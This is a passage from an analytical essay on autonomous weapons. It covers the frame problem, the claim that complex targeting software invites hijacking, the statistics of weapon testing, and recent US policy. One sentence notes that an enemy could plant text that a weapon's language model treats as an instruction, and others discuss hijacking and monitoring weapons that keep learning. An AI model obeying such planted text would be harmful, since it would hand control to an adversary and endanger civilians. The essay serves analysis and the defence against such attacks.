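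The ten-second limit does not prevent rash decisions. A program that finishes in time has checked everything on its list, but the list may not include everything that matters. If the weapon is ever to fire, its designer has to shorten the list so that the program can finish, and any shortened list may leave out the passengers.

Many possible weapons fall between the rash one and the idle one. Suppose that a drone proposes 100 attacks, ten of which would be unlawful because of some fact that is not obvious. A short check catches six of the ten and never runs out of time, so the drone makes 90 lawful attacks and four unlawful ones. A longer check catches nine but runs out of time on half of the lawful attacks, so the drone makes 45 lawful attacks and one unlawful one. The longer check reduces the share of unlawful attacks from about 4 per cent to about 2 per cent, but it also prevents half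 the lawful attacks. These numbers are invented, and in an open environment nobody can be confident of measuring the real ones. But the example turns the dilemma into a question about rates, and Arkin can then reply that soldiers make mistakes too.

Klincewicz thinks it is too optimistic to say that simple if-then rules and better computer vision would be enough for weapons to do without a solution to the frame problem. In his view, deciding what is militarily necessary, or what counts as a target, means searching a space of possibilities that is probably very large and that nobody has fully specified. He notes that Arkin himself did not expect machines to assess military necessity in the field in the near term.

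#### What Klincewicz leaves open

Klincewicz says in a note that it is controversial how to state the frame problem and even whether it exists. He asks sceptics to take the story of the robots as showing how far software like the governor is from the general knowledge of a living creature. His argument can still work on this weaker reading, but it is less precise, since a gap in knowledge might close gradually as machines learn more.

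In the other note, he says he does not explicitly consider machine-learning solutions, though he does discuss neural networks as an alternative to reasoning with symbols and allows that the frame problem might not affect them in the same way. In 2015 he could still call sophisticated programs of this kind a promissory note, but they now exist. His choice between rashness and stalling therefore applies better to a governor that deduces consequences than to a trained network, which cannot stall in the same way. A network can still act rashly if it gives no weight to something its training did not cover.

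Klincewicz assumes that machines will solve the problem, at least approximately. He bases his main argument, which is about hacking, on the complexity of the software they would need.

### Categories for the battlefield

Klincewicz observes that Dennett's robots never face the representation problem because their categories are given to them in advance. When the first robot carries out its plan for the wagon, the word "wagon" in its program already refers to the wagon because Dennett stipulates that it does. A robot on a real battlefield has to connect its categories to objects itself.

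Klincewicz finds both problems in the wording of Arkin's scenario. The drone has "encountered and discriminated" the convoy and the taxi is "clearly identifiable", which assumes that the machine can represent them. The governor goes on to "assess" and "determine" whether an attack is permissible, so it is also assumed to be able to find what is relevant.

A machine could solve either problem without solving the other. A drone with an excellent category for "civilian" will still miss the family if nothing makes it look inside the truck. A drone that looks inside but has categories only for vehicles and people will find five people and be unable to represent that they are refugees, not soldiers. Adding categories is often easier than knowing when to use them, but "civilian" is hard to add because civilians share no visible feature and fighters may dress like them.

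*Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, by the computer scientist Sharkey (2009), concentrates on this difficulty. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer then needs a definition of a civilian, and the laws of war do not provide one it could use. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who does not belong to certain categories of combatant, and Sharkey argues that a robot might be able to detect with its cameras and infrared sensors that something is human, but not much more.

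This argument is weaker than it was in 2009, because networks learn categories from examples without a written definition. But somebody has to label the examples, and two photographs that look the same may need different labels. If a farmer and a fighter carry the same rifle down the same road, the difference between them may be what each did yesterday, and a network can't learn to detect that from photographs, however many it is trained on.

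The Protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian. This is a good default, and a programmer can code it, but it protects people only when the machine detects uncertainty, and a classifier can assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

### Other routes to the same difficulty

Sharkey does not mention the frame problem, but he comes close to it when he says that there are infinitely many circumstances in which lethal force is inappropriate. His examples include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. In either case, a machine might correctly classify the people as armed or as members of an enemy force and still miss the fact that should stop it from firing. Designers could write a rule for either case now that he has mentioned it, but his point is that they could not have written a rule for every such case beforehand.

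Sharkey finds a similar gap in proportionality, since there is no known way to measure how many civilian deaths a given military advantage is worth. He would base the judgment on how the military outcome would probably have differed without the attack, and would weight a target's value by the probability that it is really there. He later distinguished an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose a weapon and an aim that keep civilian harm low, which software already helped human planners do in 2009. The hard problem is to decide whether the target justifies the remaining harm. Arkin's search through weapons and release positions solves the easy problem. For the hard one, Arkin's prototype relies on a necessity score from a person and a table with invented limits.

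Sharkey accepts that people also get this wrong. He cites a case reported by the journalist Seymour Hersh, in which CIA drone operators in Afghanistan in 2002 mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile that killed three people. According to later reports, the three were local men looking for scrap metal. The operators had human common sense, but they were looking at a small picture from far away. This suggests that some failures to recognise what matters come from the information available rather than the kind of mind.

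#### Reading intentions

Sharkey also says that telling civilians from insurgents requires a theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's intentions and predict what they will do. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello similarly argue that a robot among civilians would have to attribute mental states to the people around it.

Briggs explicitly connects this with the frame problem in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He argues that a robot needs more than a system for ethical reasoning to behave ethically. It must also be able to solve the frame problem in moral situations and correctly infer what the people it works with believe and intend. His example is a deliberately simple set of ethical rules in a simple setting, where the robot still needs a surprising amount of computational machinery to obey them.

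These abilities overlap in practice, though Briggs treats them as separate. Suppose a drone detects a man digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation channel. Judging which is more likely might require knowing who owns the field, whether it is planting season, and whether farmers in this valley get their water at night. A machine that infers intentions has to find the facts that reveal them, and nobody can list those facts in advance for every kind of behaviour. An enemy also has an interest in hiding his intentions, whereas the human collaborators Briggs is concerned with usually have an interest in making theirs clear to the robot.

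#### Reconciling the rules

Schieman, who writes from the US Military Academy at West Point, discusses what it takes to follow the law, also without naming the frame problem. Legal rules range from very specific to very abstract, and some depend on a word whose meaning is hard to fix. For example, Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air. This rule can be strict or require very little, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is.

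A further difficulty, which he calls the "global reasoning problem", is that an agent can seldom apply a rule in isolation. It has to reconcile the rule with others, decide which takes precedence, and consider past cases. For example, the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, but a machine could not get that reading from the text alone.

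Schieman's other example concerns medical vehicles, which the 1949 Geneva Convention protects if they carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that appeared to be giving medical care, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. In Arkin's governor, any prohibition overrides any obligation, but a prohibition that refers to the emblem would not cover an unmarked vehicle, so the governor could permit the attack. Schieman argues that whether the rules strike the right balance depends on the purpose of the protection and on the circumstances, and that the governor considers neither.

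This resembles Fodor's claim that anything a reasoner knows may bear on a conclusion, except that here it is rules, not facts, that may bear on it. The problem is more manageable than Fodor's because the written rules are finite and lawyers can work out many of the conflicts between them beforehand. But it becomes as open-ended as his when the right reading of a rule depends on the situation. Schieman does not think the difficulties are insoluble, since people cope with them and AI has often advanced unpredictably.

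### Complying without knowing the law

Schieman raises a strong objection to his own argument. People in a war zone need only that weapons act as the law requires, and a weapon might learn to do this from examples without representing the law. Language models learned grammar in roughly this way. If such a weapon broke the law less often than soldiers do, everyone might be better off. Schieman has some sympathy with the objection and does not claim to settle it, but he gives three reasons to doubt it.

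His first reason comes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who holds that an agent follows a rule only if its acceptance of the rule explains what it does. Someone typing in an office complies with the ban on unlawful killing, and also with imaginary rules, such as one that requires typists to wear shoes, but none of these rules guides the typing. By itself this is a weak reason to reject a weapon, because a civilian it spares is no worse off if the weapon did not accept the rule. The explanation matters mainly for prediction, since without knowing why a machine has complied so far, we have little reason to expect it to comply somewhere new.

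Schieman also argues that the machine would learn, at best, something very like the law. For example, it might learn to avoid attacking civilians other things being equal, whereas the law forbids intentional attacks on them absolutely. Because trained networks are opaque, its designers could not be confident which rule it had learned. Like the network that took snow as a sign of tanks, the machine might also learn a shortcut, such as "do not fire at buildings with red crosses", and then fail to protect a hospital when snow covers the cross on its roof.

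His remaining doubt is about technology. He says systems that learn from data do well on cases that fall between the ones they know, but have struggled to extend what they have learned to new tasks and contexts. This was a fair description when he wrote it, but it depends on the state of the technology, and he mentions signs that larger networks gain new abilities. A weapon's designers would have to determine how far the description still holds for their own system.

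These reasons count against relying on learned compliance alone, but they do not show that representing the law would solve the problem. Arkin's governor represents the rule about cultural landmarks explicitly and would still permit an attack beside a cemetery that is missing from its map. Either method can omit a fact that matters to the decision. The omission is easier to find in the governor, because a lawyer can read its list of constraints before the mission and see that it has no entry for a burial in a field. A designer could also combine the two, using trained networks to describe the scene and written prohibitions to block attacks, but the prohibitions would then depend on what the networks had learned to describe.

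## The argument that solving the problem makes weapons easier to hack

In the second half of his 2015 paper, Klincewicz supposes that engineers have escaped the choice between a rash weapon and a stalled one. He argues that their success would create a new danger, because software good enough to fight lawfully would be complicated enough for an enemy to hack. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

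1. To fight lawfully, a weapon must at least approximately solve the relevance problem and the representation problem.
2. Any software that solves them will be extremely complex.
3. More complex software has more bugs.
4. Hackers can use some of these bugs to take control of the weapon.
5. A hijacked weapon would do far more harm than soldiers who disobey orders or break the law of war.
6. The moral case for deploying such weapons, which is that they never disobey or crack under stress, therefore fails.

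Klincewicz is less worried about accidents than about hacking. A bug might make a weapon fire too early and kill a friendly soldier, but he expects the military to find such bugs over time and thinks the rare ones that remain might be an acceptable risk. But a hacker looks for a bug deliberately and chooses when to use it.

### Two clauses of the 2012 directive

Klincewicz finds the same conflict in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the American directive. One clause requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures" that could lead to unintended attacks or let unauthorised people take control. Another requires safety devices, protection against tampering and information security. Klincewicz thinks a weapon can satisfy the first clause only by solving the relevance and representation problems. He reads the second as requiring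 the weapon to be "un-hackable", and argues that the software needed to satisfy the first makes the second difficult or impossible to satisfy.

The directive requires only "appropriate" safeguards, in keeping with the harm that a failure could do. It also refers to an information security policy in which the Department of Defense (2002) called for "appropriate levels" of protection and several layers of defence, which makes sense only if any one layer might fail. In a later policy, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the department defines protection against tampering as protecting "critical program information", a narrower aim than keeping every hacker out.

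The two clauses therefore don't contradict each other, but Klincewicz is right that designers face a trade-off. Software that looks for passengers in a truck might prevent some unlawful attacks but also give hackers more code to search for bugs. The directive requires officials to minimise both dangers but doesn't specify how much of one they should accept to reduce the other. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) rewords both requirements but keeps them.

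### Whether the software has to be complex

The first premise concerns only weapons meant for open environments. Klincewicz doubts that any simple algorithm would be enough for these weapons. He expects them to need many search programs, each designed for one kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in dense forest. These programs would pass their results to a decision procedure like Arkin's governor.

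Machine learning moves much of this complexity out of the code and into the weights. A fairly short program can run a network with a billion weights. Klincewicz mentions the size of a program, the sophistication of its algorithms and the number of its features as predictors of bugs, and the weights add little to any of these. A bad weight may cause the network to mistake a construction vehicle for a tank, but it does not let an attacker run commands on the weapon's computer.

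The weapon would still contain a lot of ordinary code. It would need programs to decode camera images, steer, receive messages and load new missions, and the libraries that run networks quickly are large.

Learned models also have weaknesses that programmers cannot fix by correcting a line of code. An enemy might show the model misleading images or corrupt its training examples. These attacks usually misdirect a weapon without giving the enemy command of it. An enemy could come closer to command if the weapon uses a language model to read messages or signs, because the model may treat text planted by the enemy as an instruction.

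### From bugs to hijacking

Klincewicz supports the link between complexity and bugs with research from 1990 and 2009, which is older than the networks a weapon would now use. He also lists software failures, including the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded because its engineers had reused old code, and a Patriot missile battery that failed to protect a barracks because of a rounding error. These cases show that bugs can kill, but even a very simple program can contain a rounding error.

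*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Rigorous testing reduces such errors, but the paper describes error-free software as unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications.

Larger programs generally contain more bugs, but a bug does not always give a hacker control. Some bugs never have any effect, and others only crash the program. Klincewicz gives the buffer overflow as an example of a more dangerous bug. It occurs when a program receives more data than it has set aside memory for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and if it contains commands, the computer may carry them out. Hackers can sometimes take control of real machines. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, security researchers have remotely disabled or taken over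 the steering and brakes of cars.

A larger program is more likely to contain a bug that hackers can exploit. As a rough calculation, suppose there is one bug in every 1,000 lines of code, and one bug in 1,000 would let an outsider take control. If the bugs are independent, the chance that at least one of n bugs would do so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Lines of code an outsider can reach | Bugs | Chance of at least one that gives control |
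|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The rates are invented, but they support Klincewicz's view that a very large program is almost certain to have a flaw that hackers can exploit. They also suggest that limiting the amount of code that handles outside data would make a weapon safer. Hackers can exploit a bug only if their data can reach it, so a weapon with ten million lines of code might be fairly safe if only 10,000 of them handle anything from outside.

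#### Confining the complex part

Another defence would be a program that inspects the weapon's software for malicious changes. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses a result from the theory of computation to show that no such program can be right in every case. In its example, terrorists have tampered with the control software of vehicles. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles to check their autopilots, and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. Any program the drones run will get some cases wrong. The paper concedes that these cases might be rare and artificial, since the proof concerns the worst case.

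A designer can avoid this limit by confining the complex software instead of inspecting it. A small program could sit between the complex software and the trigger, and pass on a firing command only if the weapon is inside a permitted area, the mission's time has not run out, and the weapon has not used up its allowed shots. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program this small does what its specification requires.

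They have already done so for seL4, an operating system core of roughly 10,000 lines of code that isolates programs from one another. In a project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Testers who started with control of one part of its computer failed to break into the rest.

A small program of this kind could not check whether a truck has picked up a family, because that would require the complex software it is meant to confine. A hijacker could therefore still make the weapon attack civilians within the permitted area and time. Forged navigation signals might also give the program a false location for the weapon. The program limits the harm a hijacker can do, but it does not make the weapon's choice of targets trustworthy.

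### Cutting the link

Klincewicz considers several ways to keep hackers out, including firewalls and a policy of developing security software before weapons. He thinks it naive to rely on them, because hackers have broken into almost every part of the military's computer infrastructure at some point. He takes more seriously the idea of a weapon with no communication link, which hackers could not reach during its mission even if its software were full of bugs.

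He accepts that such a weapon would be difficult, if not impossible, to hijack, but its owners could not send it new orders either. It would be like an artillery shell that picks its own target, useful only on fairly stable and predictable battlefields such as open desert or water. He adds that taking people out of the decision entirely would make it hard to assign responsibility if everyone acted in good faith and the weapon still killed innocent people.

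The relevance problem supports his point about stable settings. If a family climbs into the truck after launch, a soldier watching from a nearby hill cannot call off a weapon that has no link, so the weapon has to detect the family itself. Cutting the link removes one danger but makes the weapon depend more on its own ability to identify what matters.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Klincewicz's security argument, but MacIntosh's *Fire and Forget* (2021) defends weapons that nobody can recall. A radio link that lets the user recall a weapon might also let an enemy take it over. MacIntosh argues that if the mission is likely to do enough good without the link, it would be wrong to lower the mission's expected moral value by adding one.

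This reasoning requires a good estimate of two risks. Suppose that in 100 missions the user would have reason to recall the weapon five times, and an enemy would hijack it once if it had a link. The weapon without a link is better only if one hijacking would do more harm than five mistaken attacks. In an open environment, the user may not know how often a reason for recall will arise. MacIntosh accepts that users have reason to reconsider if they discover that the death toll is much higher than expected, but with a weapon without a link they would discover this too late.

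A compromise would be a link that can carry only the command to stop. The code that receives the command could be small enough to verify. An enemy who forged the command could make the weapon useless but could not order an attack. An enemy could also jam the signal, which would leave the weapon no easier to recall than one without a link.

Cutting the link also doesn't prevent tampering before launch, when someone could alter a component or the mission data. The Department of Defense (2012) addressed the risk of sabotage to critical parts of its weapons in a separate instruction. Removing every outside signal is not easy either. Klincewicz notes that a weapon without satellite navigation would have to work out its position from its surroundings, another complex problem that would need more software.

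### Comparing a hijacked weapon with a disobedient soldier

Klincewicz's argument depends on hacked weapons being significantly worse than soldiers who break the rules. He admits in a note that he takes this for granted, and he says that a rigorous defence would need a quantitative assessment of the risks, which he does not attempt.

The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. If we count only deaths, deploying the weapons does more harm than good when

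p × H > B

where p is the chance of a hijacking in a given year, H is the number of people it would kill, and B is the number of wrongful deaths the weapons prevent each year because they do not disobey or panic. Suppose that B is 20 and a hijacked robot would kill 50 people. The robots then do more harm than good only if the chance of a hijacking is above 40 per cent a year. But robots with the same software share the same bugs. If a hacker could take over 100 of them at once and kill 5,000 people, a chance above 0.4 per cent would be enough. Soldiers rarely all disobey at the same moment, so this possibility gives Klincewicz's assumption some support. Limits on ammunition, area and time would reduce H again.

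His evidence about p is weak. Militants in Iraq recorded the camera feeds of American Predator drones but did not gain control of the aircraft. An RQ-170 stealth drone was also lost, possibly to hacking. Both were remotely piloted aircraft, so neither case involved software that had solved the relevance problem. If anything, the cases suggest that the risk from hacking depends on what a new weapon replaces. An autonomous drone without a communications link might be harder to hijack than a remotely piloted one, even if it is easier to hijack than a soldier.

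#### Klincewicz's later version

Klincewicz (2018) tries to fill this gap in *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths*. The paper no longer relies on the frame problem and instead argues that weapons good enough to outperform soldiers will be complex enough to hack. The argument explicitly includes machine learning, but it covers only mobile weapons that could eventually replace soldiers, which excludes fixed gun turrets, missile defences and mines.

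Klincewicz concedes that experience with these weapons is too limited for anyone to calculate the danger, which leaves "uncertainty, not risk". He compares the situation with the nineteenth century, when people wrongly predicted disaster from electricity in the home. He thinks we can do better by looking at past weapons.

He rejects the machine gun as a model because it caused massive casualties among troops who attacked in large formations, and armies no longer fight that way. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, since they can also kill at a distance without exposing their user. Fear of mutual destruction discouraged nuclear powers from fighting each other directly, so they fought through proxies or against much weaker opponents. Weaker opponents look for small attacks with large political effects, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did.

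A hacked robot would be well suited to such an attack. Klincewicz imagines hackers making one fire on civilians far from any war, attack its own base, or commit a massacre for which the world would blame its owner. They might also only threaten to do these things. In a fifth scenario, the technology spreads to tyrants, whose robots would obey orders to shoot protesters. In that case, he notes, people might be glad the robots could be hacked.

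The analogy explains well why someone would want to hijack these weapons, but it does not show how often they would succeed. Nuclear weapons would be even more valuable to a hijacker, and nobody is known to have hijacked one. That is only mildly reassuring, because nuclear weapons are few and closely guarded, while autonomous weapons may be cheap and numerous.

Klincewicz nevertheless now holds that deploying these weapons is not morally permissible. This is a stronger conclusion than that of his 2015 paper's abstract, which claimed only to undermine one of the moral justifications for them. His emphasis on obedience has also changed. In 2015, the attraction of robots was that they would never act outside the chain of command, but in 2018 he counts a soldier's ability to refuse an illegal order as an advantage over robots.

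#### Reasons that do not depend on obedience

Some arguments for autonomous weapons hold even if soldiers behave well. The philosopher Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) that states should spare their own troops unnecessary danger, psychological harm and guilt. Robots can also take risks that soldiers should not, so they could sometimes use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to kill. On this view, the weapons need only follow the law of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average.

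These reasons would hold even if hacked robots were worse than disobedient soldiers. A large enough danger of hijacking could outweigh them, and Riesen allows that other objections might too. But a critic who relies on hijacking would have to estimate how likely it is and how many people it would kill, and Klincewicz gives neither figure.

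## What tests and limits on use can do for reliability

The owners of an autonomous weapon need to know how often it will attack the wrong target even when nobody has hijacked it. They can test it before use and restrict where, when and against what they use it. Neither measure requires the weapon to understand anything. The two depend on each other, because test results are a guide only to conditions like those of the test, and restrictions can keep the weapon within those conditions.

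### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers put a weapon through n independent trials and it makes no wrongful attack in any of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution to

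(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can therefore say that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that it is below one in a million would take three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,750 trials instead of 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

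The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Driving the same 30 trucks past a camera 100 times produces 3,000 trials, but they are not independent and provide little evidence about trucks in general.

The testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If they check only whether the weapon hit a military vehicle, hitting an army truck with a family inside counts as a success. They need a separate figure for the targets the weapon misses, because a weapon that never fires will never hit the wrong target.

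An overall failure rate can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow. The weapon made no mistakes in those either, but 30 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent, so the testers could not promise a lower rate for a winter campaign. If none of the trials took place in snow, they could not promise any rate for it.

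### Why testers cannot cover everything

If testers list 30 conditions that can each be present or absent, such as snow, smoke, darkness, passengers and farm machinery, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Testing each combination once, at one trial per second, would take 34 years, and a single trial shows very little about how often the weapon fails in that combination.

Testers can instead aim to cover every pair of conditions. Thirty conditions form 435 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations (both present, both absent, or only one or the other present), which makes 1,740 combinations in total. Each trial covers 435 of these, and eight well-chosen trials are enough to cover them all. These trials will reveal the error if the weapon always mistakes a tractor for a tank in the dark, but probably won't if it does so only once in 100 times.

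Random testing can cover larger combinations. If the testers toss a coin to set each condition, then in 3,000 trials a particular combination of five conditions will come up about 94 times, one of ten about three times, and one of 15 probably not at all. The billion combinations are therefore less of an obstacle than they seem if most failures depend on only a few conditions.

A bigger difficulty is that testers may not list every condition that matters. Reiter's solution to the logical frame problem works only if the designer's list of possible changes is complete, and a test plan depends on its list of conditions in much the same way. If no trial includes a clinic that has moved into a school, running more of the same trials will not show how the weapon would respond to one. Testers can reduce this danger by taking the weapon, unarmed, to real towns, and by asking people who did not design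 it to try to fool it. A real town contains things that nobody would have thought to simulate, but a trial there covers only what is in the town that week.

### The same machine in two places

The same error rates can also give very different results in different places, as with the tanks and construction vehicles in the city that was rebuilding. In another invented example, an army uses a classifier both in a provincial town and near the front. The classifier detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones.

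| | Provincial town | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 10 | 500 |
| Civilian vehicles | 990 | 500 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 19.8 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 98% |

If a weapon attacked everything the classifier flagged, it would hit about 20 civilian vehicles in the town and ten near the front. The attacks in the town would be much harder to justify under the rule of proportionality, because the army would be destroying about 20 civilian vehicles to hit nine or ten military ones.

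To be right 98 per cent of the time when it flags a vehicle in the town, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 0.02 per cent of civilian vehicles, a hundredth of its present rate. Proving this would take about 15,000 trials with civilian vehicles and no false alarms. Designers could also add a second sensor with the same error rates and let the weapon attack only when both sensors flag a vehicle. If their errors were independent, about 96 per cent of attacks in the town would be right. But the errors may have a common cause, such as a lorry carrying a long pipe that looks like a gun barrel to both sensors.

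The easiest solution is to keep the weapon out of the town. This requires a commander to know roughly what mix of vehicles is in each place, and the mix can change within hours if the army withdraws and refugees start using the same road.

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and laws of war, uses this dependence on place to argue against critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), he argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a weapon is reliable without specifying the task and the user. Even a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a marine who keeps the sand out of it will get better results than an untrained person. An autonomous weapon also depends on the people who maintain it, load it and repair its software.

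Wood also distinguishes unreliability from predictable misbehaviour. An anti-radiation missile generally flies towards the strongest radio source in its field of view, and it cannot tell a civilian radar from a military one. If it destroys an airport's radar, it has worked as designed, and the mistake was to fire it there.

This is a good reason not to give a weapon a single reliability score. But users can predict what the missile will do because its rule fits into one sentence, and nobody can state a large neural network's rule so briefly. Wood replies that opaque systems can still be reliable, as soldiers and assault dogs are. That is true, but a handler trusts a dog because of its record, which is evidence only of how the dog will behave in similar conditions.

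### What American policy requires

The American directive of 2023, which is still in force, requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and to test it under realistic conditions. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions.

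These requirements are sensible because they cover the conditions of use as well as the machine. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials, so the officials who review the weapon decide what counts as "sufficient". Tests also cannot cover countermeasures that the enemy has not yet invented.

Other American decisions in 2026 were mostly about speed. On 28 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported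 in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

The safety of the faster process depends partly on whether officials count a move to different surroundings as a material change. If the army moves an autonomous anti-drone gun from a desert base to one beside a city, the gun and its task stay the same, but there are now hobby drones and light aircraft nearby, so a larger share of its attacks may be aimed at the wrong targets. Still, repeating the same review in the same conditions wastes time, the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use as they were, and many counter-drone weapons are not autonomous.

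Two days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The targeting doctrine that officials revised in April also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. None of the reports on these changes mentions a new standard for testing autonomous weapons.

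### Weapons that go on learning

Test results describe the version of the program that was tested. Most AI systems are static, meaning their weights stay fixed after training, so the version in the field is the one that passed. A continual-learning system keeps updating from new data after deployment. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej argues that certifying such a weapon may become less meaningful as it learns, because it may change in response to conditions that were not present in testing. An enemy can also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort the data it learns from.

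If a weapon passes 3,000 trials and then updates its weights overnight, the result is a different program with no test record. It probably behaves much like the old version, but nobody can tell from the weights where it differs. If the enemy has been firing rockets from white vans, the weapon may now treat all white vans as military vehicles, including those of bakers and plumbers.

The American directive requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The simplest way to comply is to keep the weights fixed during missions, then retrain the weapon at base and test it again before its next use. Engineers can quickly run a new version through 3,000 recorded scenarios, but they also need a supply of new scenarios. If they reuse the same ones and keep only the versions that pass, they will gradually select versions that suit those scenarios,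 and passing will be weaker evidence of reliability.

Fixed weights also rule out learning by trial and error, which *Common Sense Is All You Need* proposed as an answer to the relevance problem. If a weapon learned this way in an unfamiliar town, nobody would have tested the version operating by the end of the day.

Areej recommends limits on where and when learning weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and a reliable way to switch them off. Monitoring works only if someone finds out who was in the vehicles the weapon attacked. Monitoring can also be slow to reveal a rise in failures. If a weapon's failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, there is only about a 40 per cent chance of any failure in its next 50 attacks.

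### Limits in place of understanding

If tests cannot show that a weapon will recognise everything that matters, its users can try to arrange things so that it does not have to. This is the core of Wood's reply to the critics, which he sets out most fully in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He argues that the law does not require a weapon to understand the situation it is in:

1. The rule of distinction applies to people who carry out attacks. A bomb cannot distinguish anyone from anyone, and it is still lawful to use one against a military target. After launch, an autonomous weapon only executes a process, so the legally important choice is the decision to deploy it.
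2. In wars between regular armies, telling targets apart is largely a matter of recognising objects. Warships have few civilian look-alikes, military jets fly much faster than airliners, and soldiers usually wear uniforms.
3. Enemies who want to surrender have to show it clearly, and attackers do not have to guess at hidden intentions. Even ships and aircraft can give a recognised sign, by lowering their flags or waggling their wings.
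4. If a weapon cannot recognise some kinds of protected people or objects, its users can restrict its targets, its area and its time of operation so that it is unlikely to meet them.

In Wood's main example, an enemy command centre is in a city, next to an office building. The centre usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and destroying it is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices, or send in a small armed drone. The drone is good at recognising combat dress and moderately good at recognising weapons. Wood expects it to kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

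Wood concludes that the attacker would have to use the drone, because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm. One objection is that the drone aims at the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills him incidentally. Wood answers that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, with the same intention and the same knowledge that civilians will die. He acknowledges that a core claim in his reading of the law is controversial.

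The example is strong because the drone can do no more harm inside the building than the bomb would. If a school class were visiting, the drone might shoot some of the children, but the bomb would kill them all. The drone is therefore the better choice even if nobody knows about the class.

But this reasoning works only if the drone stays inside the building and the attacker would otherwise drop the bomb and could do so lawfully. If the attacker learns that the class is there, the bomb may become unlawful, and the attacker then cannot defend using the drone by saying that a bomb would have been worse.

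If Wood is right, the argument from the relevance problem has to change. Somebody still has to judge which facts matter, but the commander can do much of this before launch, and the weapon then only has to behave predictably within its limits. Those limits have to remain adequate until the attack is over, which is harder to ensure when civilians enter the area, fighters wear no uniform, or a target's status changes after launch.

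#### Civilians who enter the area

Wood gives the example of an autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench within narrow limits of place and time. He argues that nobody would expect gunners shelling the same trench to make a new judgment before each shell, so the weapon arguably does not need to either.

Much of the safety here comes from the time limit, which reduces the risk to civilians even if the weapon cannot recognise them at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians wander into the area about once every ten hours. The chance that some will arrive during a ten-minute attack is under 2 per cent, but over five hours it is about 39 per cent.

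The calculation assumes that the attack does not affect where people go, but villagers might run into the trench to shelter from fighting nearby. A gunner with an observer could then stop firing, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Attackers who have no contact with the weapon may not find out in time to do so. Ten minutes is also much longer than most shells spend in the air, so the comparison with artillery is closest when the weapon's window is very short.

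#### Fighters without uniforms

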